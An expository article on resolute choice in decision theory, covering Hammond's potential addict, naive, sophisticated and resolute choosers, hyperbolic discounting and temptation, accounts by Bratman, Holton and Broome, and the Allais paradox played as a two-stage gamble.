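# Resolute choice: whether an agent that remembers its past decisions can act on a plan

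## Plans, local choices and three ways to face a later choice

Resolute choice means following a plan adopted earlier, even when the agent would choose differently had it never adopted the plan. For example, a woman decides on Sunday to have only one drink at Monday's party. At the party she wants a second, but she declines it because of Sunday's decision. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and prefers. In most of that theory, past decisions matter only through the options they have left open. On this forward-looking view, Sunday's decision gives the woman no reason to decline on Monday unless breaking it would make her worse off. Defenders of resolute choice think the decision can give her a reason even if breaking it wouldn't.

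Decision theorists draw such problems as decision trees, which are diagrams of a sequence of choices and chance events. A tree has a node at each point where the agent chooses or a chance event occurs, and an outcome at the end of every path. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent could reach in one tree. If the tree contains chance events, the plan is conditional on them ("walk if it is dry, take the bus if it rains"). A policy is a more general rule that maps what the agent has seen and done to what it does next, across many trees, including ones the agent has never thought about. For example, "one dinner out this week, on Friday" is a plan, while "never eat out two nights running" is a policy.

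An agent's local preference at a node is the preference it would have among the options still open if it had made no plan. A problem arises when the agent's local preference at a later node is for an option that departs from the plan.

### The potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond published the standard small example in 1976, and Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, works through it for each kind of chooser. Someone is deciding whether to take an addictive drug. At the starting node, n₀, he can abstain or try it. If he tries it, he reaches a second node, n₁, where he can stop while the drug is still harmless or continue and wreck his health. Chance plays no part, so there are three possible outcomes.

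At n₀ he ranks "try and stop" above "abstain", and "abstain" above "try and continue". At n₁ he is an addict, which in this example means that he prefers continuing to stopping, the reverse of how he ranked them at n₀.

The rest of the discussion assumes that he learns nothing new between n₀ and n₁ and that he can still stop at n₁. If he stopped because he found out the drug was impure, he would be revising his plan on new information, which nobody objects to. Addiction here is a preference and not a compulsion. If he were physically unable to stop, "try and stop" would not be a plan open to him.

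### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser starts on the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow through. In Hammond's example, it sets out on "try and stop", but at n₁ it prefers to continue, and does so. It ends up with the outcome it initially ranked last.

Lotito, like much of the literature, uses "myopic" and "naive" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. A myopic chooser judges each choice as if it were the only one it would make, so it has no plan to abandon. It would presumably try the drug because one dose is pleasant and harmless, then take the next because by then it wanted to. The naive chooser has a good plan but wrongly expects to follow it.

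A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that its later self will in fact carry out. The method is backward induction: work out the last choice first, and use that prediction to settle each earlier choice. The last choice is at n₁, where the agent will prefer to continue, so trying leads to addiction. That strikes "try and stop" off the list. Back at n₀ the real comparison is between abstaining and becoming an addict, and the agent abstains. (When tastes change, the agent has to predict the choice at n₁ from the tastes it will have there, and then judge the result by the tastes it has at n₀.)

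A resolute chooser foresees the reversal as clearly as the sophisticated chooser does. It decides at n₀ to try the drug and then stop, and at n₁ it stops because it decided to, although it would rather go on. This is the best of the three outcomes by the ranking at n₀, and only the resolute chooser gets it.

### Which principle each chooser gives up

The obvious objection to the naive chooser is that it lacks dynamic consistency, which is agreement between the plan an agent judges best at the start and the choices it makes at the plan's later nodes. The formal version in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) requires that if each plan that is optimal at the root of the tree is trimmed to what it prescribes from some later node onwards, the result is exactly the set of plans that are optimal at that node. The naive addict fails this condition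 because the trimmed plan is "stop" and the optimal choice at n₁ is "continue".

To judge consistency, we have to compare an agent's moves with the plan the agent actually adopted. Lotito notes a weaker notion of consistency, also found in Hammond's work, on which no agent can be inconsistent, because any series of moves carries out some plan. For example, the naive addict's moves carry out the plan "try and continue".

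The resolute chooser faces a different complaint, that it violates separability. This is the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. One can test for a violation by cutting the tree at a node and giving the agent the remaining part as a new problem with no history. If the agent would choose differently in the new problem than at the same node in the full tree, it violates separability.

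Someone with the addict's tastes who faced "stop" or "continue" at n₁ as a new problem would continue. The resolute chooser has the same options and tastes but stops, so resolute choice violates separability at n₁. This is the only violation in the tree. At n₀ there is no history to ignore, since the whole tree is already the new problem.

The plan "try and stop" prescribes stopping at n₁, but the agent would choose to continue in the history-free problem. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's judgement at n₁ to match the plan, and separability requires it to match the choice in the history-free problem, so an agent that has adopted the plan cannot satisfy both. The sophisticated chooser avoids this conflict by never adopting the plan.

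However, how the sophisticated chooser values a plan depends on whether it can fix the plan in a single move or must carry it out through successive choices. Suppose a clinic offered it a binding agreement at n₀ that allowed a single dose and then no further access to the drug. The sophisticated chooser would sign, because this is its favourite outcome. Without the clinic, it rejects a plan with exactly the same outcome, because it would have to carry out the plan by its own later choices. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose analysis Lotito follows here, treats indifference to this distinction as a third condition on rational choice, alongside dynamic consistency and separability. Each chooser in his scheme drops exactly one of the three.

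| Chooser | At n₀ | At n₁ | Outcome, as ranked at n₀ | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | tries | continues | worst | dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | abstains | would continue | middle | valuing a plan the same whether it fixes it at once or carries it out in steps |
| Resolute | tries | stops | best | separability |

The last column shows why the naive chooser's bad result does not by itself prove resolute choice right. The sophisticated chooser also avoids addiction, and someone who finds separability obvious will think it reasonable to accept the middle outcome instead of the best in order to keep separability.

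### Precommitment, habit and changed preferences

Several things look like resolute choice from outside, since they also end with the agent stopping at n₁.

The clinic is an instance of precommitment, which means removing or penalising a later option in advance so that the later self cannot or will not take it. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, introduced both variants and found them common in everyday life. People join savings clubs that pay poor interest, and Strotz had his own nine-month academic salary paid over twelve months, giving up interest he could have used. His epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a milder device, a payroll scheme that moves part of a worker's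 wages into a pension fund and charges a stiff penalty for withdrawals.

All of these change the tree, either by deleting the "continue" branch or by attaching a penalty to it large enough that the agent locally prefers stopping at n₁. The resolute chooser leaves the tree as it is. Both branches stay open at n₁ with no added penalty, and the agent still takes the one it locally disprefers.

If resoluteness works, it saves the resources a precommitment device would use and also keeps the agent's options open. Strotz thought people precommit less than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and want that flexibility. A resolute agent leaves the branch open, so it can still take it if something unforeseen turns up.

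Someone who does what he planned only out of habit is not choosing resolutely. Suppose a man always stops after one dose of anything, from long practice, and would have stopped here whether or not he had planned to. He does not meet the definition of resolute choice, which requires the agent to do something it would not have done "had it not adopted the plan". In Lotito's account, the resolute agent acts on its resolve intentionally, which also rules out doing the planned thing by reflex.

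Resolute choice is harder to distinguish from a change of preference. If adopting the plan caused the agent to want to stop when it reached n₁, it would face no conflict there and would simply be taking the option it preferred. The same goes for an agent with a strong preference for keeping its word to itself. Once the outcomes include whether it kept its word, "stop" may be what it most wants. Lotito's definition separates resolute choice from these cases by requiring the agent to choose something it disprefers.

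But some supporters of the idea have moved towards the opposing view. Michael Bratman at first held that rationality sometimes requires sticking to a plan against one's current preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his more recent work suggests that in such cases there may be rational pressure to change the preferences. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, describes McClennen's own agent as one whose earlier deliberation produces a rule that guides its later choices and shapes its preferences to fit. If that is right, the agent's behaviour at n₁ does not by itself show whether it overrode its preference or no longer had it. To tell, an observer would have to know what the agent would choose from the same options without a prior plan.

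### Where the idea came from

Strotz raised the problem for a consumer who picks the best plan for spending a fixed stock over time and is free to reconsider later. He found that the consumer will generally disobey the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. He offered two remedies, precommitment and consistent planning, which is choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. He dismissed in a sentence the idea of keeping to a plan only because it was once optimal, saying this is not rational if the plan is no longer the best one. Hammond (1976) reduced the problem to a reversal of preference, leaving out consumption and calendar time, and gave consistent planning its present name, sophisticated choice. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen gave the option Strotz had dismissed its name, resolute choice, and its full defence, though Lotito also lists papers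 of his from 1988 among the antecedents. McClennen argued largely from results, and the two-stage Allais gamble illustrates this argument best. Later writers have meant several different things by "resolute", but the differences matter only when an agent's preferences are cyclic.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent that respects separability can forget how it got to where it is. At n₁ it needs to know only that it can stop or continue, and how it ranks the two. A resolute agent must also remember something about its past. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* makes the general point that McClennen's notions of commitment and coordination presuppose more basic ones, including memory. The next question is what the agent has to remember.

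If the addict at n₁ remembers deciding on the plan to try the drug and then stop, he knows that resoluteness requires him to stop.

He might instead remember only his past choices, including that he tried the drug. If he also knows how he used to rank the outcomes, he can infer that he planned to stop, because he preferred abstaining to addiction and would not have tried the drug without meaning to stop. This inference works only if he had a plan and did not try the drug on impulse.

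Or he might recall the options he gave up, in this case abstaining. He would then know that continuing would leave him with something he once ranked below an option he turned down. This does little to help the addict, since his tastes have changed and he may no longer care. It can help much more when an agent's preferences are stable but incomplete, meaning that it cannot rank some of its options against each other.

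Decision theorists usually assume that the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it knew or did earlier in the tree. Under that assumption, all of this information is available together. In the absent-minded driver problem, the agent lacks perfect recall. But perfect recall does not make an agent resolute, since the naive addict may remember his plan exactly and still take the next dose.

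The addict's case, and every case like it, raises two questions: whether the agent can follow the plan, and whether it is rational to follow it if he can. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem for resolute choice. It contrasts resolute choice with sophisticated choice, which is credible because, if one thinks of the agent at each node as a separate player in a game, no player wants to depart from what the sophisticated plan assigns to it. The resolute addict at n₁ does want to depart from his plan. Answering yes to one of the two questions does not settle the other. A man may have excellent reason to stop and find that he can't, and a machine that always executes the instruction it stored yesterday will follow its plan whether or not it is rational to do so.

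## Temptation: a preference that reverses when the reward is near

The potential addict's tastes change because of the drug he takes. In ordinary temptation, a preference can reverse just because a reward gets closer in time. People and other animals care less about a reward the longer they must wait for it, which economists call discounting the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that they often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, but switch to the smaller one when it is close. This is how someone can plan every month to start saving for retirement and then spend the money instead.

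### How the reversal happens

Suppose an agent can have a reward worth 50 on day 10 or one worth 100 on day 12. It values a reward of size V that is D days away at V/(1 + D), which is called hyperbolic discounting because the graph of value against delay is a hyperbola. On day 0 the agent values the smaller reward at 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger at 100/13, or about 7.7, so it prefers the larger. On day 10 it values the smaller at the full 50 and the larger, still two days away, at 100/3, or about 33, so it now prefers the smaller. Its preference switches on day 9, when it values both at 25.

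The agent has learned nothing new about the rewards or their dates, but the extra two days now matter more to it. On day 0 they reduce a reward's value by about 15%, and on day 10 they reduce it by two thirds. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, traces such reversals to this pattern, in which concern for a reward falls off proportionately faster in the near future than in the far future. If the agent's concern fell by the same proportion with each day of delay (exponential discounting), two extra days would always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion, and the agent's preference would never reverse, even if it were extremely impatient.

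Suppose the agent chooses on day 10 whether to take the 50 or wait. A myopic agent takes the 50 without ever having made a plan. A naive agent plans on day 0 to wait, but takes the 50 on day 10. When it makes the plan, it would pay nothing for help in waiting, because it expects to wait anyway.

A sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the 50. Foresight let the potential addict avoid the worst outcome by abstaining at the start, but this agent has no similar option. Unless it can bind itself, it ends up with the same 50 as the naive agent. Binding itself on day 0 would raise the value of its prospects from 4.5 to 7.7, so it would give up as much as about 3.1 immediately to do so. If it could give up part of the larger reward instead, it would give up as much as 40 of the 100, because from day 0 even 60 on day 12 looks better than 50 on day 10.

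The resolute agent waits, receives the full 100 and pays nothing.

### Whether the later self gains

McClennen argued that in cases like this the agent's earlier and later selves can both gain if the agent keeps to a plan. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent can defend such a plan both when it plans and when it chooses, because planning saves scarce resources that it values at both times and that precommitment would use up. Suppose that binding uses up 30 of the larger reward, a loss the sophisticated agent would accept.

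| What the agent does | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits without binding itself (100 on day 12) | 7.7 | 33 |
| Binds itself for a fee of 30 (70 on day 12) | 5.4 | 23 |
| Takes 50 on day 10 | 4.5 | 50 |

The earlier and later selves both prefer waiting freely to binding. The sophisticated agent binds itself anyway because its earlier self can't rely on its later self to wait, so both selves do worse than they could have. If the later self would cooperate, the earlier self could avoid paying the fee for binding.

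However, the later self likes a third outcome best. If the agent reaches day 10 without having bound itself, the outcome in the middle row of the table is no longer possible. The agent is choosing between 50 and 33, so by its preferences on day 10 it loses 17 by keeping the plan. The later self does gain because the earlier self saw no need to bind it, but it has that gain whether or not it waits. The gain gives it a reason to wait only if it may compare its options with one that is now closed, which separability rules out. McClennen's argument therefore shows what an agent loses by accepting separability, but doesn't give an agent that accepts it a reason to wait on day 10.

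The same chapter's second justification is that both selves may prefer keeping the plan to suffering the harm of conflict within the person. That harm could matter on day 10. If giving in would cause guilt that the agent considers worse than a loss of 17, it should wait. But then it prefers to wait, all things considered, and has no contrary preference to override.

Something similar happens if the agent thinks that one choice will settle many others. The philosopher Richard Holton discusses this idea, which he credits to George Ainslie, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*. A smoker may believe that if she resists this cigarette she will quit for good, and that if she smokes it she never will. In the numerical example, suppose the agent will face seven such choices, three days apart, and believes on day 10 that it will make them all the same way. Always waiting is then worth about 86 and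 never waiting about 84, so it prefers to wait. Holton doubts that a smoker can reasonably believe that smoking this cigarette means she will never quit, since many people quit only after several attempts. Even when such beliefs are sound, they produce a sophisticated agent with a longer view, which waits because of what waiting will bring.

Natalie Gold, in a chapter for the volume *Self Control and Rationality*, also treats self-control as cooperation between the agents who act at different times. She argues that on the standard theory, early agents can try to influence later ones, but there is no rational way to exert willpower. She offers team reasoning as a rational way to do so. In team reasoning, each member of a group asks what the group should do and then does its part. If the day-10 agent reasons as a member of a team that includes its earlier and later selves, it can ask what they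 should do together. In the numerical example, the members disagree about which outcome is best, so someone still has to decide whose ranking the team adopts.

### Regret at the end of the plan

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, offers one way to choose between the rankings. He imagines a diner who likes wine but wants to work after dinner. She prefers generally having one glass to generally having two, and has a policy of stopping at one. But in the middle of most dinners, she briefly prefers to have a second glass just this once. Bratman asks whether following the policy at that moment can be rational by the standard of her own attitudes, without assuming that she has misjudged what is good.

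Bratman argues that people coordinate their lives through plans and policies, which works only if they don't abandon them too easily. He concludes that there is a presumption in favour of following through, even when the agent has reopened the question, unless she distrusts the way she formed the policy. A clear preference for an alternative is normally enough to override this presumption, and an agent who ignored such a preference would be guilty of what he calls "policy worship". But the diner knows that she would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. A planning agent normally identifies with how she will see things later, so this knowledge can discredit her present preference, in which case the presumption stands.

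Bratman's test is known as the no-regret condition. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare divide it into two clauses: at the plan's end, you will be glad if you stuck with the resolution, and you will regret it if you didn't. In the numerical example, the plan ends on day 12. An agent that received the 100 would presumably be glad it had passed up 50 two days earlier, and one that took the 50 would wish it had waited.

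It is less clear how much this argument depends on the policy. If foreseen regret can discredit the diner's preference for a second glass, it should also discredit that preference in a diner who has no policy. Perhaps that diner should decline too, in which case regret explains both decisions and neither diner is choosing resolutely. Bratman does give the policy a role, since it creates the presumption in favour of one glass and regret only removes an obstacle. A diner without the policy would have a discredited preference and no such presumption. It is hard to say whether she should drink, and the answer determines whether Bratman has defended resolute choice or only a concern for one's future feelings.

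The condition also gives special weight to the plan's end. An agent that has just taken the 50 may feel fine about it for the rest of day 10, and it isn't obvious why its feelings on day 12 should count for more. A second argument in Bratman's paper helps here. He thinks an attitude represents where the agent stands largely because it organises her thought and action over time. The one-glass policy organises many more evenings than the wish for a second glass "just this once", so it better represents where she stands. This argument works better for a policy about every dinner than for a single plan to wait two days, which organises very little. Bratman also accepts that regret can be misguided, so he doesn't treat avoiding it as an absolute rule.

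### Resolutions and the closed question

Bratman's diner reconsiders and still declines, whereas Holton thinks the agent succeeds by not reconsidering. He defines a resolution as an intention that is partly meant to defeat contrary inclinations the agent expects to have. Weakness of will, for Holton, is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Someone who resolved to work this evening because she expected to be tempted away, and is then tempted away, is weak-willed. Someone who drops an intention to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals to her is only fickle. Revising a resolution can be reasonable if the resolution was silly. If a man resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, he would be stubborn to continue.

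Holton distinguishes revising a resolution from reconsidering it, which means suspending it while deciding again what to do. An agent who reconsiders under temptation is likely to revise, because desire can overwhelm or corrupt her judgement. But she can't put the resolution out of her mind either. A smoker who has resolved to quit has to notice when she is reaching for a cigarette, because she does it automatically. She needs to do what Holton calls rehearsing the resolution, which means staying aware of it, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without suspending it. Rehearsing without reconsidering takes effort, and Holton calls the capacity for that effort willpower. He thinks willpower affects what people do independently of the strength of their desires and intentions.

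Part of Holton's evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who told children that they could ring a bell at any time for one cookie or get two by waiting for an adult to return. Children who could see either reward were far worse at waiting than children who could see neither. Those who succeeded mostly distracted themselves by singing, covering their eyes or, in one case, taking a nap, and occasionally reminded themselves that they were waiting for two cookies. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider their decision to wait. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that seeing cookies makes children want a cookie more. Even seeing the larger reward could have had this effect, because it was two of the same cookie.

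In his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton describes a resolution as an intention to act paired with a second-order intention that protects it. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. If smelling smoke can lead the smoker to think that one cigarette is fine, it can also lead her to think that reopening the question is fine. Holton's earlier paper suggests a reply. It says that people leave a resolution alone because of ingrained habits and tendencies, and that anyone who is deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. A habit can therefore keep the smoker from reconsidering without her having to reason her way out of temptation each time.

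This reply limits how far Holton's account can support resolute choice. The agent that decision theorists describe compares its options at every node, so on day 10 it works out that it values the 50 at 50 and the 100 at 33. By Holton's standard, it has already reopened the question. His account explains how people with limited attention can reasonably keep their resolutions, but it doesn't give an agent that has already compared the rewards a reason to wait.

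### What the tempted agent has to remember

On Holton's account, the agent must at least remember that it resolved to wait, because a forgotten resolution can't stop it from reconsidering. It may also remember why it resolved to wait, but this can weaken its resolve. Holton cites Karniol and Miller's finding that people who concentrate on the benefits of holding out are more likely to give in, because under temptation they judge those benefits to be smaller. This effect appears when the two rewards are roughly comparable. When the reward for holding out is much larger, thinking about it seems to strengthen people's resolve. The hyperbolic discounter shows how remembering the reason could lead an agent to give in. If it recalls that it resolved to wait because it valued the 100 more than the 50, it can check whether it still does and find that it doesn't, whereas an agent that recalls only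 the resolution has no remembered valuation to recheck.

Bratman's diner needs to remember more. Her presumption holds only if she doesn't distrust the way she formed the policy, so she needs some idea of how she formed it. She might reasonably give less weight to a policy she adopted in a panic.

McClennen's agent has the most to remember. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* argues that it must recall how the two options it is ranking relate to a third, the precommitment it would otherwise have faced. Without that memory, the agent could not consider the middle row of the table or make the only comparison on which its later self gains.

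In the same chapter, Piper adds that commitment presupposes evaluation. To carry out a plan, the agent has to judge it superior and keep applying that judgement until it acts. Piper claims that an agent who does this is disposed to make its later choice fit its earlier one, and that resolute choice is therefore an exercise of reason and not of will. The hyperbolic discounter, like the naive addict, can remember its plan but no longer judge it superior. But if the agent's evaluation stayed fixed, there would be no temptation to explain, so Piper's conditions describe an agent that has overcome temptation more than they explain how it might do so.

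### Can an intention create its own reason?

In all these accounts, something the agent did in the past affects what it should do now. Holton illustrates the difficulty with a young, healthy smoker who would do well to quit soon. She has no reason to skip this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to quit next week, but she apparently does if she has resolved to quit today, and her resolution seems to have created that reason. Bratman called this bootstrapping and rejected it. John Broome, in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), supports the objection with the example of an act that you have no reason either to do or to avoid. Suppose you decide to do it. If your intention is a reason, the balance of reasons now favours the act and you ought to do it, although all you did was make up your mind. Broome finds this implausible.

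Bratman answers that his presumption is only a burden of proof and does not count as an extra reason. Holton answers that the smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, which is different from a reason not to smoke. He concedes that once she reconsiders, her resolution is one consideration among many and may well be outweighed.

Broome's own explanation of why intentions matter gives the tempted agent less support for waiting. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) argues that rationality requires coherence among a person's attitudes. For example, it requires that if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, you intend the means. You can meet this requirement by intending the means or by giving up the end, so it doesn't follow that intending the end gives you a reason to take the means. But the agent that gives up its plan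 on day 10 and takes the 50 also meets the requirement, so it doesn't favour waiting.

*Resolutions provide reasons* (Bales and Handfield, 2021) defends the claim in its title, which the others avoid. Its example is the Cookie Monster, who resolves to eat cookies only at weekends. On Monday he sees some cookies, and his craving leads him to believe, falsely, that he can stop after one. Bales and Handfield think his resolution gives him a second-order reason, that is, a reason to discount or ignore other reasons, in this case the deliciousness of the cookies. They point out that agents who are motivated by their resolutions tend to do better by their own standards, and they treat success that comes from an agent's own choices as some evidence that the agent is rational.

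To block bootstrapping, they say that a resolution provides reasons only if the agent both forms and retains it rationally. A resolution to stab oneself usually fails the first condition. They accept that a resolution can tip the balance between two equally good jobs, but if the other employer then raises its wage slightly, the resolution fails the second condition.

These answers work for those cases, but temptation depends heavily on the second condition. Whether the agent may rationally retain its resolution on day 10 is almost the same question as whether it may rationally wait, and Bales and Handfield say they have no general theory of retention. The Cookie Monster is a fairly easy case because his belief on Monday is false. The hyperbolic discounter has no false beliefs, so it would need some other justification for keeping its resolution.

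### Whether only the present counts

A more radical objection denies that an agent's past has any special authority over it. In *Time-slice rationality*, Brian Hedden argues that, for the purposes of rational evaluation, the relation between a person now and the same person yesterday is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the two claims that make up the view in Hedden's later book: all requirements of rationality concern how an agent is at a single time, and your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, the day-10 agent should defer to the day-0 agent's plan no more than to a stranger's.

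On day 0 the hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait and plans to do so, but on day 10 it prefers the 50 and takes it. At each time its preferences are coherent and it acts on them. If it is irrational, then, it must have broken a requirement that holds across time and does not reduce to requirements on single moments. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* uses this irreducibility as the test for whether a requirement is fundamentally diachronic, and Hedden denies that any requirements are.

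A defender of resoluteness can reply that the memory of having resolved is a present state, so even Hedden must let it count for something, perhaps as evidence. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) defends resoluteness along these lines, by having the agent attend to its disagreement with its past judgement. The tempted smoker would treat her earlier verdict somewhat as she would treat the opinion of a sensible friend who disagreed with her. This reply needs no special tie between earlier and later selves. It helps when temptation has distorted a judgement, as it has distorted the Cookie Monster's. It helps less when an agent knows all the facts and simply cares less about day 12 than it used to, because discovering that someone else is more patient isn't evidence of a mistake.

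The review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different difficulty, which is that people have goals that take years to reach. A student who wants a degree, for example, has to choose a subject and stay committed to it. Hedden can answer that the student's situation on each day gives her reasons to continue, partly because the courses she has already passed bring the degree closer. The example shows that people do badly without stable commitments, but not that they are irrational whenever they drop one. Bratman disputes Hedden's starting point more directly. In his argument about which attitudes speak for the agent, the agent is a person whose agency extends over time. Someone who accepts that will see the preference for 50 on day 10 as a passing episode in the agent's life, whereas for Hedden it belongs to the only agent there is to assess.

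Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, finds a conflict between using a theory of rational choice to assess choices and using it to guide them. He argues that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but could guide action only from another. Anyone comparing the agents from day 0, or from outside, can see that the resolute one gets 100 and pays no fee. But the agent needs guidance in the middle of day 10, when it no longer holds the ranking that supports waiting. Bratman tries to reconcile the two perspectives by having the agent look ahead to day 12, which works to the extent that the agent cares on day 10 about how it will feel on day 12. Holton's agent gets its guidance from a habit, which it can assess only when it is not tempted.

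## The Allais gamble played in two stages

The potential addict's tastes change because of the drug, and the tempted agent's preference changes because the reward gets closer. An agent whose tastes stay the same can also turn against its plan, if the way it treats risk violates the independence axiom. McClennen developed resolute choice mainly for such agents.

### The independence axiom

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries. They are easiest to compare as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

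| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice, safe | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| First choice, risky | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| Second choice, safe | $0 | $1M | $1M |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people choose the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, tickets 1–89 pay the same under either option, and the two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets.

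Under the independence axiom, a part that both gambles share, like tickets 1–89, should make no difference to which one an agent prefers. For any lotteries A, B and Q and any probability p above zero, an agent should prefer A to B if and only if it prefers "A with probability p, otherwise Q" to "B with probability p, otherwise Q". Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives the example of someone who may get to play a game tonight and prefers a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer to a 20% chance of a pint. By the axiom, this preference should stay the same if the chance of playing goes down. In Allais's choices, A is a certain $1M, B is a 10/11 chance of $5M, p is 0.11, and Q is $1M in the first choice and $0 in the second.

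Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, obeys the axiom. It values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results, so tickets 1–89 add the same amount to both options and cancel out. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes can produce the common pattern. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory one of its standard formulations, violated it himself when he was first presented with Allais's choices. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself he had made an error.

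An agent that cares only about money could have these preferences. The pattern therefore can't always be defended by saying that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million, so that "$0" is a different outcome in each choice.

### How waiting reverses the choice

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory, called risk-weighted expected utility, on which such preferences can be rational. It starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With three prizes, the value of a lottery is

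u(worst) + r(probability of at least the middle prize) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(probability of the best prize) × [u(best) − u(middle)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because a 10% chance of an improvement counts for only 1% of its value.

Suppose the agent has this second function, and that $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safe option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the risky one is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. The agent therefore prefers the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, which is the common pattern.

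Lotito describes an example from Howard Raiffa (1968) that turns the first choice into a problem with two stages. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 9:00 the agent draws a ball. If it is orange, the agent gets $1M. If it is white, the agent chooses at 9:05 between $1M and a gamble that pays $5M with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. At 8:55 the agent considers what to do if the ball is white.

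At 8:55 the plan to take the million is worth 1 and the plan to gamble is worth 0.9901, so the agent plans to take the million. If it then draws a white ball, at 9:05 the million is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65. The plan was for exactly this case, but the agent now gives more weight to the chance of $5M, which has risen from 10% (weighted at 1%) to 91% (weighted at 83%).

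A naive agent plans to take the million and then gambles. A sophisticated agent also gambles, but knows in advance that it will. This makes it hard for experimenters, who have to rely on watching people's choices in such trees, to tell the two apart. The two behave differently if they can pay at 8:55 to fix their choice before the draw. Suppose the fee reduces the value of a certain million from 1 to 0.995.

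| Chooser | At 8:55 | At 9:05, if the ball is white | Value of the whole prospect at 8:55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | keeps the fee, expecting to take the million | gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | pays the fee | has no choice left | 0.995 |
| Resolute | keeps the fee | takes the million | 1 |

The sophisticated agent would pay any fee that cost it less than 0.0099. It ends up with less than the resolute agent whichever ball it draws.

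This agent has no such conflict in Allais's second choice, where an orange ball pays nothing, because it prefers to gamble at both times. An agent that preferred the certain million at 9:05 would have a conflict in the second choice but not the first. In 1989, the economist Mark Machina showed that an agent with Allais's preferences will depart from its plan in one of the two trees, whichever option it prefers at 9:05.

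### Paying to avoid free information

The sophisticated agent pays to avoid free information. It pays the fee to choose before it knows the colour of the ball, although it could choose afterwards for nothing.

A resolute agent never does this. Whatever it could choose in ignorance, it can also plan to choose regardless of what it learns. Free information therefore leaves it with all the plans it had before and adds some that depend on the news. Since it can carry out whichever plan it ranks highest, the extra plans can't make it worse off by its ranking at the start. (This assumes that the news isn't upsetting in itself and that nobody else acts differently because the agent has heard it.)

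News can also rule out plans for a sophisticated agent by changing what the agent will want to do later. In the urn example, it rules out "take the million". Expected utility maximisers don't have this problem, because they value a plan by multiplying the probability of each possible piece of news by the expected utility of what the plan then prescribes, and adding up the results. Choosing the best option after each piece of news therefore also maximises the total.

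The sophisticated agent avoids the news that the ball is white because that news alone would make it want to gamble while it could still lose. It would gladly wait for the news if, after a white ball, someone would also tell it whether the gamble is going to win. It would then gamble only when it was sure of $5M, which would give it a 10% chance of $5M and a 90% chance of $1M. At 8:55 this prospect is worth 1.01, more than a certain million.

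### Hammond's argument

Hammond, who devised the example of the potential addict, argued in 1988 that conflicts like this one count against the agent's preferences. He started from the premise that a rational agent judges acts only by their consequences. Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) divides the argument into two requirements. First, at every node the agent should choose what it prefers among the prospects still open, given what it predicts it will do later. Second, it should end up with the prospect it would have picked if it had made a single choice at the start. If splitting the choice into steps changes what the agent gets, something other than the consequences must have influenced it.

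Suppose an agent meets both requirements, and that one urn pays $1M for an orange ball while another pays nothing for it. After a white ball, the agent has the same options with either urn, so by the first requirement it makes the same choice. By the second requirement, it would also have made that choice at 8:55. At 8:55, the agent faces Allais's first choice with the first urn and his second choice with the second urn, so it must choose the safe option in both or the risky option in both. The argument also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probability of each prize, however many stages there are. Hammond shows more generally that an agent whose behaviour in decision trees is consequentialist in his sense must satisfy the independence axiom.

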